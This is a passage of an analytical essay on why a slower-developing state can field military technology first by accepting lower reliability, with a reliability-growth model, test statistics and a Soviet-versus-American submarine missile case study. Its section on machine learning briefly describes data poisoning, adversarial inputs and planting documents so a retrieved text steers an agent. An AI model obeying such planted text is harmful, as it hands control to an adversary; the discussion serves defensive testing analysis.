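# Development Speed and the Early Military Deployment of New Technologies

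## The question and its terms

Fielding a military system means giving it to operational units for real use. This comes after invention and demonstration, often by years, and the state that leads in research does not always lead in fielding. Scholars of military innovation have studied this gap for decades. Their main finding, as summarised in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), is that a new technology's effect on world politics depends more on how governments and armed forces adopt it than on the technology itself.

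A state that develops a technology faster may not field it first, because the fielding date also depends on how reliable the system must be before the state lets its forces use it. Suppose one state has a working prototype two years before its rival but spends four years testing and correcting it, while the rival spends one. The first state has a development lead of two years, but the rival has a fielding lead of one year. The rival fields first because it has a looser reliability requirement, meaning the highest failure rate a state will accept in a system it fields.

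The slower developer deploys first only if its looser requirement saves more time than its slower development loses. An early deployment date doesn't prove that the requirement was loose, since urgent need or an easier task can also lead to early deployment.

### The delay between a working technology and its use

Armed forces often take years to adopt a technology that already works. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) gives two American examples from the Cold War: early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the Navy's first attempts at networked battle management. Both were technically viable but spent years in limited trials or niche roles before the forces used them widely. Kreps attributes these delays to long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine (the agreed way of fighting). Of these causes, only testing has much to do with predictable operation. Services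 can spend years disputing who should own a weapon without learning anything about whether it works, so a long delay is poor evidence of a strict reliability requirement.

Kreps argues that artificial intelligence (AI) has cut the gap from years to months. Project Maven, an American programme to detect objects in video automatically, went from training its algorithms to operational use in under a year. India deployed Akashteer, an air-defence network that uses AI, in 2024, before fully codifying the procedures for it. Her memo collects fast cases and doesn't count slow ones, so it shows that a few months can be enough but not how often they are.

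It is also unclear which states benefit from a shorter gap between prototype and deployment. If every state deploys a technology within months of building a working prototype, a state that is a year ahead in development will be nearly a year ahead in deployment. If only some states deploy that quickly, the slower ones can lose a development lead of several years.

### What counts as being first

The answer to "who was first?" depends on the event one counts. There are at least five candidates:

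- Invention: someone builds the first working example.
- Demonstration: the system performs in a trial or exercise, usually under conditions its developers have chosen.
- First unit equipped: an operational unit receives the system.
- Declared operational status: the government announces that the system is ready for use.
- Use at scale: the forces have the system in numbers and fight differently because of it.

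The United States declares a new system operational in two stages. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a system generally reaches initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can employ and maintain it. It reaches full operational capability when all of them do. Each programme sets its own specifics, so the same label can cover one squadron or ten. The guide places operational testing, in which ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions, between a first small production run and the decision on full-rate production. A few copies therefore exist before testing ends, and a government in a hurry could give them to a unit and claim to have deployed the technology first.

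Which navy was first with the aircraft carrier depends on the event chosen. Horowitz credits the Royal Navy with inventing it in 1918. No navy was better with battleships, and the British at first wanted carriers mainly to supply spotter aircraft for them. The American and Japanese navies made the carrier a mobile airfield with striking power of its own. Britain was first to invent the carrier, but the United States and Japan were first to use it on a large scale in the role that transformed naval warfare. Horowitz attributes the reversal to the Royal Navy's commitment to the battleship and does not cite tolerance of failure as a factor.

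Fielding begins when an operational unit has the system and can use it, so a parade or a test flight does not count. A comparison between two states is sound only if it uses the same event for both. If a government is secretive, its declared date may be the only one available.

### Predictable operation

Predictable operation means that a system does what its operators expect across the conditions in which they will use it. This differs from high performance. A missile that always lands within a kilometre of its target is inaccurate but predictable, and planners can allow for the error with a larger warhead or more missiles. A missile that usually lands within ten metres but occasionally goes far off course is harder to plan with, regardless of its average error.

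The most familiar part of predictable operation is mechanical reliability, such as whether engines start, seals hold, and circuits survive heat and vibration. Procurement officials group reliability with maintainability, availability and similar qualities as the "-ilities", which the DAU (2021) glossary defines as the operational and support requirements a programme must address. Engineers can measure reliability by running many copies of a device for many hours and counting the breakdowns.

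Consistent behaviour in new conditions is harder to measure, because someone has to think of the conditions to test. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Their software had handled the crossing wrongly, although no part had worn out.

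Weapons engineers also have to plan for opponents who study the weapon, not just for natural hazards such as storms. Opponents jam radio links, feed false signals to sensors, break into software, and look for the inputs on which the system performs worst.

Finally, commanders must be able to control the system, which means knowing roughly what it will do next, directing it and stopping it in time. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Kreps cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under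 stress. Even when equipment passes every test, the equipment and its crew together can still do something nobody intended.

A reliability requirement covers several kinds of failure, and states may differ on which kind they fear most. Horowitz and colleagues report that in nuclear early warning, American officials worry chiefly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. The same sensor could be reliable enough for one government but not for the other.

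### Why machine learning makes predictability harder to establish

Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from patterns in data instead of from rules that programmers write. Engineers can count their hardware breakdowns as they would for any other equipment. New conditions, enemy interference and control are harder to assess, and the difficulty starts with the way testing works.

Testers cannot try every input, so they divide the possible inputs into classes that should each produce one kind of behaviour, test a representative of each class, and concentrate on the boundaries between classes. This method is sound only if the inputs tested are representative of the rest. An engineer can read the code of a hand-written rule and see why they should be. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training, and nobody can find such a reason by reading them,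 so testers rely on observing the network's outputs. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes a 2017 report to the Pentagon in which JASON, a scientific advisory group, called deep neural networks immature in reliability, maintainability and verification, and doubted whether the usual methods of software validation could be applied to them immediately. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models still cannot interpret their internal mechanisms.

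Richard and colleagues took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them. An agentic system is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and keeps a memory. Testers must therefore judge a whole chain of steps, in which a small early difference can change everything after it. In one of the paper's examples, a planning system gives two staffs different plans from identical inputs, though neither staff has made an error. An agent that passed its test in March may also behave differently in June because of what it has stored in memory since, while the recorded software version is unchanged and nothing prompts a new test.

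Systems that learn also give an opponent new ways to attack them. Horowitz and colleagues describe adversarial data, which cause a network to misidentify what it sees with high confidence, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. In 2019 they knew of partial mitigations for adversarial data but no solution. Agents built on language models can also treat text they retrieve as an instruction, so an opponent who plants the right document may be able to steer the system. Checking the document's format will not reveal the attack.

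To control a system, a supervisor needs an accurate idea of what it is likely to do, the authority to intervene, and enough time. Opaque and changing systems are harder to predict, and fast ones leave less time. Richard and colleagues imagine officers who supervise software that continuously reassigns units. The faster it produces proposals, the less time the officers have to examine each one, and once they approve nearly all of them, the software in effect makes the decisions.

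These arguments have limits. Richard and colleagues infer the strain on testing from documents and from the properties of the systems. They ran no experiments, and classified programmes may already handle some of the problems. They also leave out classical machine learning, such as a narrow image recogniser, so their findings do not fully apply to a drone that only locks on to a vehicle. They think testers could still support modest claims as methods mature, for instance that an agent behaves acceptably in one closely defined role. Older software can also behave unpredictably, as the F-22 pilots found.

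### The decision to field

A fielding date depends on more than test results. Richard and colleagues separate testing, which generates data, and evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, from the determination to field. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, makes that determination by weighing the evaluators' judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. Two governments can therefore read identical test reports correctly and still decide differently. Tests can settle less about machine learning than about a new truck, so the fielding date for machine learning depends more on how much unpredictability the authority will tolerate.

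A state may accept a known failure rate in a new technology, or choose not to find out what the rate is. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, is an example of the second. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic phenomenon called vortex ring state, which in April 2000 caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no foreign competitor in discussing the case. Scharre relates it to armed forces' general willingness to tolerate accidents, which caused nearly 32 per cent of American servicemembers' deaths between 2006 and 2020.

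A country's tolerance for risk can also change. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces formal risk thresholds for dangerous technologies to American nuclear researchers, who devised them during an arms race with the Soviet Union. The paper argues that AI technologists are now using another arms race as a pretext to discard those thresholds. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, quotes Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

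A serious objection to all this is that a state gains little by fielding a system with large safety flaws early. Armed forces want their systems to work, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, and such a system does not work well. But the same article names the difficulty of validating AI as a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. If validation is holding the Americans back, a rival that validates less can field AI sooner, and everyone, including the rival, may learn how bad the flaws are only when the system is in use.

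### Possibility, history and advantage

Comparing development times and reliability requirements can show whether a slower developer could field a weapon first. It is harder to establish whether any state has done so because it tolerated more failure, since the date a weapon entered service is often public but the reasons for accepting it seldom are.

Whether fielding a technology first brings a lasting advantage is a separate question from the others. According to Horowitz, much depends on how fast others can copy the technology. Technologies with commercial uses tend to spread quickly, so the first adopter's lead is short, while purely military ones that are costly and complex spread slowly. He considers a scenario in which the Chinese military is "more willing to use" algorithms for battle management than the United States, and thinks it might gain enough to shift power in the Asia-Pacific.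 He adds that this assumes the algorithms operate as designed. A state that fielded them early by testing less would have weaker grounds for that assumption than one that had waited.

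## How a lower reliability requirement can offset slower development

A small model shows how far a looser requirement can make up for slower engineering. Suppose two states work on the same kind of weapon, which at first fails in half of its uses. Their engineers find and fix faults at a steady pace, so the failure rate falls by the same proportion every year:

q(t) = q0·e^(−kt)

Here q(t) is the share of uses that fail after t years of work, q0 is the share that fail at the start, and k measures how fast the engineers improve the weapon. A state fields the weapon when q(t) has fallen to its reliability requirement. State A, with requirement q_A and improvement rate k_A, therefore fields after

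t_A = ln(q0/q_A) / k_A

and the same formula, with its own values, gives the date for State B. Let State A be the faster developer and the stricter one.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement rate (k) | 0.5 a year | 0.3 a year |
| Time to reach 10% failures | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Time to reach 1% failures | 7.8 years | 13.0 years |
| Reliability requirement | 1% | 10% |
| Fielding date | 7.8 years | 5.4 years |

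State B fields its weapon almost two and a half years before State A, although State A is ahead in development throughout. State B's weapon fails 10 per cent of the time when it enters service, while State A's unfielded weapon already fails only 3.4 per cent of the time. Someone who counted only weapons in service would wrongly conclude that State B was ahead in development.

State B is first whenever t_B is smaller than t_A, which rearranges to

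k_B/k_A > ln(q0/q_B) / ln(q0/q_A)

With these numbers the right-hand side is ln 5 / ln 50, or 0.41. State B therefore fields first if its engineers work at more than 41 per cent of State A's pace, and in the example they work at 60 per cent. Because the condition depends on logarithms, loosening the requirement modestly gains little time. If State B allowed a failure rate of 5 per cent instead of 10, it would still accept five times as many failures as State A but would field less than two months before State A.

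If State A begins h years before State B, State B deploys first only if h + t_B is less than t_A. Here, a head start of more than about two and a half years puts State A first. With a two-year head start, State B still deploys first by about five months, but by then State A's weapon fails only 1.3 per cent of the time.

The head start that matters is in reliability work, and the date of a state's first prototype can be a poor guide to it. In *System Acquisition Strategies*, Perry, Smith and colleagues (1971) advised the Pentagon to begin development austerely, show first that a system performs, and leave the more expensive demonstration of reliability for later. They expected this order to expose most technical problems cheaply, and did not recommend early fielding. But a state that follows their advice can show a working prototype long before its rival and still have most of its reliability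 work left to do.

### Where the requirement comes from

The model so far takes each requirement as given, but a government chooses it. Suppose a fielded weapon brings a benefit b each year, the forces use it m times a year, and each failure does harm D, as the government itself counts harm. The expected net benefit in a year is b − mqD, so fielding pays once

q < b/(mD)

If State A expects 10 units of benefit a year from a weapon it uses 100 times a year, and counts each failure as 10 units of harm, its break-even failure rate is 10/(100 × 10), or 1 per cent.

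State B's break-even rate could be 10 per cent because it cares little about failure. If it counts only 1 unit of harm where State A counts 10, its break-even rate is ten times higher. State B could instead need the weapon badly, perhaps because it fears an attack. If it counts the full 10 units of harm per failure but expects 100 units of benefit a year, its break-even rate is again 10 per cent. In both cases, State B fields the weapon after 5.4 years, with the same failure rate in service. Because b and D affect the date only through their ratio, an observer cannot tell from the date which of the two is unusual.

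State B could also field its weapon on the same date by giving it an easier task. If the weapon then failed only 5 per cent of the time at the start, State B could wait for the same 1 per cent failure rate as State A and still field it after 5.4 years. Outsiders could identify this explanation from the weapon's failure rate in service, if they could measure it.

Telling indifference from urgency takes evidence about what a government does besides fielding early:

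- When the emergency passes, a government that acted from need should restrict the weapon or withdraw it until it works better, whereas an indifferent one has no reason to.
- A government in urgent need still has a strong reason to limit the damage. At 100 uses a year and a 10 per cent failure rate, failures cost it 100 units a year, against 10 for an indifferent government, so it should spend much more on safeguards, training and ways to stop the weapon.
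- An indifferent government should also field early the systems that it does not urgently need.

An early deployment date and a high accident rate are not enough to show that a state was first because it tolerated failure.

A requirement may also be looser because a failure would do less damage. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, suggested that 95 per cent reliability might be acceptable for a military cartridge when its counterpart in a spacecraft needed 99.9 per cent. The military could recall a bad batch, and its cartridge was unlikely to be a critical part of a complex and expensive system. Governments can also lower D deliberately, by confining a new weapon to places and missions where a failure does little damage. A state with strict standards can then field the weapon early in a limited role without lowering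 them.

The number of uses, m, matters most for weapons that benefit a state simply because it has them, such as a deterrent it hopes never to fire. Fewer uses mean fewer failures for the same benefit, so the state can accept a higher failure rate. If the benefit comes from each use, b is proportional to m, so the number of uses doesn't affect the acceptable failure rate.

A government may also accept less reliability than its written requirements call for. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel's review for the Pentagon, reports that half of the 52 major American systems covered by the Pentagon's test office between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went on to full-rate production. The panel wrote that a perceived urgency to deploy often leads the Pentagon to field systems before they have shown adequate reliability. It added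 that the government commits to large purchases before the deficiencies are evident, which makes it costly to refuse a system later. In the model, q_A should therefore be the failure rate at which State A actually fields a system, which may be well above the rate specified in its documents.

### Why the last gains take longest

In the exponential model, each halving of the failure rate takes the same time, which is 1.4 years for State A. Cutting the rate from 50 to 25 per cent takes as long as cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. State A therefore spends 4.6 of its 7.8 years going from 10 to 1 per cent. Progress in real test programmes usually slows even more sharply.

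Engineers find faults by running the system until something fails, then trace the cause, change the design and test again. The National Research Council explains that faults causing frequent failures tend to appear early, and that removing one of them greatly improves reliability. The remaining faults are rare. A fault that causes a failure once in a thousand hours may take thousands of hours of testing to appear, and fixing it improves the overall failure rate only slightly.

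In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane found a regular pattern in test data from aircraft accessories. When he plotted the average time between failures against total test time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a reliability handbook, gives the curve as

M = K·T^α

where M is the mean time between failures, T is the accumulated test time, K is a constant, and α is the slope of the line. The statistical version, which engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model, treats failures as random events whose expected rate changes with test time:

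λ(T) = μ(1−α)·T^(−α)

Here λ is the expected number of failures per hour and μ is another constant. The added statistics let analysts put margins of error on their estimates.

*Duane plots*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts α between 0.3 and 0.6 for virtually all such test programmes. A programme at 0.3 is minimally effective, and one at 0.6 is close to the best that engineers achieve. To double the time between failures, which halves the failure rate, a programme must multiply its total test time by 2^(1/α). This factor is about 10 at α = 0.3, 5.7 at α = 0.4 and 3 at α = 0.6.

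In the handbook's worked example, a system fails eight times in a test of 1,500 hours, or roughly ten weeks. The running average, total hours divided by total failures, rises from 33 hours at the first failure to 187 at the last. This average includes early failures that the engineers have since dealt with. Allowing for them, NIST estimates that the system now runs 333 hours between failures, with a slope of 0.437. If the slope held, doubling this figure would take about 7,300 hours of testing in total, or 49 weeks instead of ten at the same pace.

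State A's strict requirement is harder to meet under Duane's curve than under the exponential model. At α = 0.4, going from 10 per cent failures to 1 per cent takes about 316 times as much testing. A rich state can shorten the calendar time this takes by testing many copies of a weapon at once. But to keep its failure rate falling at the steady 0.5 a year of the worked example, State A would have to multiply its accumulated test time by about 3.5 every year. If it could not, it would take longer than 7.8 years to field the weapon, and State B's lead would grow.

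These curves describe past tests better than they predict future ones. The National Research Council's panel accepted them for planning a test programme but did not support using them to forecast when a system will meet its requirement unless they had been thoroughly validated. It expected that validation would regularly show the models failing to predict accurately beyond the very near future.

Improvement may also stop. In *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, Jones examined 14 sets of test data from two American military handbooks and found that the final failure rate averaged 14.4 per cent of the initial rate. In several sets, the rate had levelled off well before testing ended. If State B's weapon started with a failure rate of 50 per cent and levelled off at this average, its rate would never fall below 7.2 per cent. State B could still meet its requirement, after 9.1 years instead of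 5.4, but State A could never field the same design and would have to begin a major redesign. The true floor may be lower, because Jones divides all failures by total test time and so includes faults that engineers had already fixed.

### The cost of proof

A state may want proof that its weapon meets the requirement as well as a weapon that meets it. For the simplest kind of proof, a run of trials without a single failure, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give the number needed:

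n = ln(1−C) / ln(R)

where R is the reliability the tester wants to show and C is the confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs 29 failure-free trials to show 90 per cent reliability, 299 to show 99 per cent, and 2,995 to show 99.9 per cent. Each tenfold cut in the acceptable failure rate takes about ten times as many trials, and one failure means that the tester needs a longer run.

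Showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of continuous driving. With missiles and munitions, each trial also destroys the item tested. Benedict calculated that showing 99.9 per cent reliability at only 70 per cent confidence would take about 1,200 items, which he thought too expensive in many cases.

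To have a good chance of passing a test that allows no failures, a weapon must also be much more reliable than the requirement. One that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. For an even chance, it must fail about 0.23 per cent of the time, and State A would need ten and three-quarter years to reach that rate. State B needs a failure rate of about 2.4 per cent for an even chance of passing its 29 trials, which it reaches after a little more than ten years. Its lead shrinks from two and a half years to about seven months because the slower developer takes longer to make the extra improvement. State B's advantage in the worked example therefore depends on fielding the weapon without firm proof of its reliability as well as on accepting more failures. Longer tests that allow a few failures would reduce the extra reliability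 needed but require more trials.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's post to a specialist mailing list, reasonably objects that counting trials in this way ignores what testers knew beforehand. Nobody builds a vehicle without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much a record of safe driving adds to existing confidence. Taking prior knowledge into account can reduce the number of trials needed for a familiar design, but it helps less with a new kind of weapon, about which little is known. The researcher also accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

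### Learning from use

In the model, fielding a weapon does not affect how fast it improves. In practice, users may find faults in a month that would take years to find on a test range, and war can speed this up further. A government that values this experience may field a weapon before its immediate benefit outweighs the expected losses from failure. If State A valued a year of field experience at 5 units, on top of its 10 units of benefit, its break-even failure rate would rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent and it would field the weapon after 7.0 years instead of 7.8.

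The best-developed version of this argument concerns civilian cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves in which self-driving cars improve faster the more they drive. In one scenario the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers tried.

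The result applies only partly to weapons. It comes from a simulation that assumes the learning takes place. Even the early cars in the simulation are safer than the drivers they replace, while an early weapon may be worse than its predecessor. Failures are also harder to study in war than on a public road, because a drone that disappears over enemy territory leaves little to analyse.

Learning from use also does not easily reverse a development lead. State B fields its weapon with a 10 per cent failure rate two and a half years before State A fields its own at 1 per cent. For State B to reach 1 per cent first, field experience would have to more than triple its improvement rate, from 0.3 to about 0.94 a year, as soon as its weapon entered service.

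### Accidents that cannot be undone

The break-even rule treats each failure as a separate loss, after which the weapon continues to provide its benefit, but some accidents end a programme. Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the whole industry. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

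A government that cares nothing for the victims of an accident may still be careful if an accident would make it lose the weapon. Suppose that one failure in a hundred causes an accident that leads the government to give up the weapon for good, losing future service worth 200 units. This adds 2 units to the expected harm of every failure. State A's total rises from 10 to 12, so its requirement tightens slightly and it fields the weapon after 8.2 years. If State B is the indifferent kind, its total rises from 1 to 3. The highest failure rate it accepts falls from 10 per cent to 3.3 per cent, and it fields the weapon after 9.0 years, later than State A.

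This holds only where an accident would end the programme. A government that can conceal accidents, or ignore public anger about them, may carry on, and its original reliability requirement then still applies. A government's apparently high tolerance for failure may partly reflect its freedom from the political consequences.

Waiting has another benefit when a government is unsure of the true failure rate. Another year of tests may show that the weapon is much worse than its engineers believe, and the government can act on this only if the accident has not happened yet. The more uncertain the failure rate and the less reversible the accident, the longer it makes sense to wait. An enemy who may attack next month is a reason to deploy sooner, and if rivals set their deployment dates in response to each other, b will also change.

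### When reliability does not last

All these calculations assume that a weapon that has become reliable stays reliable. Even for ordinary hardware, this is true only under the conditions of the test. The National Research Council gives the example of engineers who test a system in the cold, fix its faults and then test it in the heat. The measured reliability may fall even though the system now has fewer faults. American planners allow for such surprises. In one planning curve the Council reproduces, the goal for development testing is 90 hours between failures, the expected result in operational testing is 81, and the requirement is 65.

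Artificial intelligence widens the gap between how a weapon performs in tests and how it performs in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance can drop sharply in conditions outside the training data, even when a person would consider the differences irrelevant. The paper adds that if developers train a weapon on data from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, each adjustment after a trial fits it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics while its test results improve. The paper argues from known properties of machine learning and does not measure failure rates in weapons, so it gives good reason to expect the problem but does not estimate its size.

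Even a modest gap between test and field conditions would remove much of what State A gains by waiting. Suppose its system fails 1 per cent of the time in tested conditions and 30 per cent of the time elsewhere. If 31 per cent of its uses fall outside the tested conditions, it fails 10 per cent of the time overall. If State B's system fails 10 per cent of the time in tested conditions and 30 per cent elsewhere, it would fail about 16 per cent of the time with the same mix of uses. State A's system is still more reliable, but State B's fails less than twice as often in the field, compared with ten times as often in tested conditions.

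A related problem is that the failure-free trial numbers hold only if each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the weapon will meet. The same software generally behaves the same way given the same input, so 299 flights over one test range may provide little more evidence than a few dozen. Even a system that passed 299 varied trials could fail almost every time against an opponent who has found its weakness, and every copy running the same model would share that weakness.

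The system itself may change too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that command-advice software can drift over time in ways its operators cannot detect, and Richard and colleagues' example of an agent altered by its own memory shows one way this could happen. The National Research Council found that deliberate updates can also lower reliability, because when developers add functions in stages, the faults in the new part can outweigh the improvements in the old. After a large enough change, earlier test results no longer describe the system in service, and a state that wants proof has to repeat at least some of the trials.

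The model can include this decay. If changes in the setting and in enemy methods raise the failure rate by a proportion d each year, the net rate of improvement is k − d. With d at 0.1, State A fields its weapon after 9.8 years and State B after 8.0, so State B is still first. With d at 0.2, State A needs 13.0 years and State B 16.1. The order reverses once d passes about 0.16, because the same decay cancels a larger share of the slower developer's progress. Early fielding may speed up the decay, since an enemy can study a weapon in use much more easily than one on a closed test range.

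## Soviet and American weapons in the Cold War

On 16 September 1955 the Soviet submarine B-67, surfaced in the White Sea, became the first submarine to fire a ballistic missile. The US Navy did not do this until 1960. The Soviet lead is an ambiguous example of a slower developer fielding a cruder weapon first. American military technology was generally ahead of Soviet technology, but the two navies were building very different weapons, and neither country led in every part of them.

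### The first submarine missiles

A group of Soviet naval officers proposed a submarine-launched ballistic missile in about 1952. *Missiles Take Off From the Sea* (Zapolskiy, 1994), a memoir by a member of the launch team, reports that they took the idea to Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau was finishing the R-11, a short-range army missile. The R-11 already met several of the requirements for use on a submarine, but adapting it was hard. On land, crews stood a missile exactly upright and aligned it with surveyed points. At sea, they had to aim it from a rolling deck and keep it ready for the whole voyage without endangering the submarine. In 1956, two Soviet specialists still wrote in a textbook that ballistic missiles were too cumbersome for ships.

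The designers made the task manageable by accepting a weapon with limited capabilities. The naval version, the R-11FM, flew only about 150 kilometres, and the submarine had to surface to fire it. B-67 was a diesel-electric boat with two launchers in an enlarged sail, the tower on top of the hull. *Soviet naval ballistic systems*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the launchers took up space that had held part of the boat's battery. To hit an American port, a crew would have had to cross an ocean, come within about 150 kilometres of the shore and surface.

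The US Navy had fired missiles from submarines earlier, though not ballistic ones. *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Fleet Ballistic Missiles and Submarines*, by the Naval History and Heritage Command, begins with a 1947 launch of the Loon, a copy of the German V-1 flying bomb. In 1953 the submarine *Tunny* launched a Regulus, a cruise missile that could carry a nuclear warhead 500 miles. Five submarines took Regulus on deterrent patrols between 1959 and 1964. They too had to surface to fire, which gave away their position, so Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, asked for a missile that a submarine could launch underwater. This became Polaris, which first went to sea in the *George Washington*.

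| | Soviet boats with the R-11FM | American boats with the first Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles per boat | 2 | 16 |
| Range | about 150 km | 1,200 miles (roughly 2,000 km) |
| Position when firing | surfaced | submerged |
| Propulsion | diesel-electric | nuclear |
| Rocket fuel | liquid | solid |
| Entered service | 1956 to 1959, depending on the account | 1960 |

The Soviet date varies because historians count different events. Zapolskiy reports that five production submarines each launched a factory-made missile in 1958. Other accounts say those boats entered service in 1956 and 1957. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives 1959 as the year the navy formally accepted the missile. Military Periscope, a database of military equipment, lists a later missile, the R-13, as the first operational one, and at least one history says the R-11FM never reached an operational vessel.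 That last claim is hard to reconcile with NavWeaps' count of ten submarines that carried the R-11FM and 77 launches at sea.

If the 1958 launches mark the first equipped units, the Soviet navy had a fielding lead of about two years over Polaris but may have had none over Regulus.

### Which country was the slower developer

The United States led in nuclear propulsion by about four years. It completed *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine, in 1954, and the first Soviet one got under way in 1958. American engineers also led in solid rocket fuel, which is much safer to keep on a submarine than the corrosive liquids in the R-11FM and R-13.

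The Soviet Union was ahead in long-range rockets. Korolev, whose bureau had designed the R-11, also built the SS-6, the intercontinental missile that put Sputnik into orbit in 1957.

The two countries tested underwater missile launches at about the same time. The *George Washington* fired a Polaris from below the surface in the summer of 1960, and RussianSpaceWeb, a site on Soviet and Russian rocketry, dates the first Soviet underwater launch to 10 September that year. But Soviet missile submarines in regular service could not fire underwater until the navy converted them to a later missile, the SS-N-5.

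The Soviet navy was the first to field a short-range ballistic missile for surfaced submarines. No other country was building one, so Soviet engineers were not slower than any competitor. The United States was both faster to develop and first to field the weapon that combined nuclear power, solid fuel and underwater launching.

The Soviet Union, the slower developer, overtook the United States only if the two weapons count as the same type, a nuclear threat from the sea. Even then, the Soviet navy got its lead by choosing an easier task. It accepted shorter range, smaller numbers and less concealment. Its crews knew about these limits in advance, so the choice reduced the weapon's performance but not its predictability.

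### How much failure each navy accepted

The R-11FM failed often. NavWeaps reports that 12 of 14 test launches from land succeeded. Submarines launched 77 missiles between 1958 and 1967, and 18 of them (23 per cent) failed. Crew errors caused seven of these failures and control problems caused three. The other eight had no known cause.

Excluding crew errors, the failure rate at sea was 14 per cent, the same as in the land tests. The exact match is luck, since the land tests included only two failures and crews may also have caused some of the unexplained losses. But the figures suggest that the navy had a fair idea of how the missile itself would behave, and that much of the higher failure rate at sea came from its use by ordinary crews.

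Zapolskiy also describes plans to test the missiles' reliability in day-to-day service, to carry fuelled missiles in the launch tubes, and to check the system's resistance to blast. He took part in the programme and was proud of it, so he may have understated its shortcomings, but he gives no sign that the navy skipped testing.

The Americans were in a hurry too. To save time, the Navy lengthened an attack submarine that was already under construction so that it could hold 16 missiles. The Navy also needed a much smaller nuclear warhead than any then available, and Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory astonished his colleagues by promising one. According to the encyclopedia article *UGM-27 Polaris*, the Navy cared little whether the warhead yielded half a megaton or one megaton, as long as it fitted the missile and met the deadline.

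That warhead, the W47, went to sea with a serious fault that nobody had found. Livermore knew that an accident could set off a partial nuclear explosion in the warhead's first stage. It could not test a safer design because the United States and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, so it placed a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, which a small motor would pull out when the warhead was about to be used. The wire became brittle in storage and could then break or jam, leaving a warhead that would not explode. Livermore eventually had to rebuild the first stage.

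The W47 makes it hard to contrast a careful United States with a careless Soviet Union, because the warhead's fault came from an attempt to meet a stricter safety standard. Its safety wire made an accidental explosion less likely but also made the warhead more likely to fail when fired.

American warheads other than the W47 also entered service with too little testing. Hafemeister notes in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* that the test suspension prevented tests just as new, miniaturised warheads were joining the force. Seven new American designs entered the stockpile during those years.

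He argues that the United States has never known precisely how reliable a warhead was when it entered service. He calculates that even after ten tests without a failure, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that the true reliability was below 90 per cent. Officials recorded the reliability of the nuclear parts as 1.0 after a few successes and subtracted from that figure when defects were found. In warhead types since retired, engineers found the defects that led to major corrections an average of 1.9 years after production began, and most were design flaws.

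A rough calculation shows how much warhead defects could matter. If a Polaris missile flew correctly nine times in ten, but more than about 15 per cent of its warheads were duds, it would deliver fewer nuclear explosions per launch than an R-11FM, which flew correctly 77 per cent of the time. This assumes that every Soviet warhead worked, which is surely too generous.

Both navies tested the whole sequence from launch to explosion. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a Soviet submarine fired an R-13 with a live one-megaton warhead at the Novaya Zemlya test site on 20 October 1961. The US Navy fired a Polaris with a live warhead from a submarine in May 1962. One successful test by each navy showed that the weapons could work but was not enough to establish how reliable they were.

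### The accident on K-19

The best-known harm from Soviet haste was a reactor accident on K-19, the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine to carry ballistic missiles (three R-13s). In July 1961, in the North Atlantic, one of its reactors lost its coolant. Sailors entered the reactor compartment and improvised a cooling system, which prevented a worse accident. Radiation killed eight of the crew within weeks.

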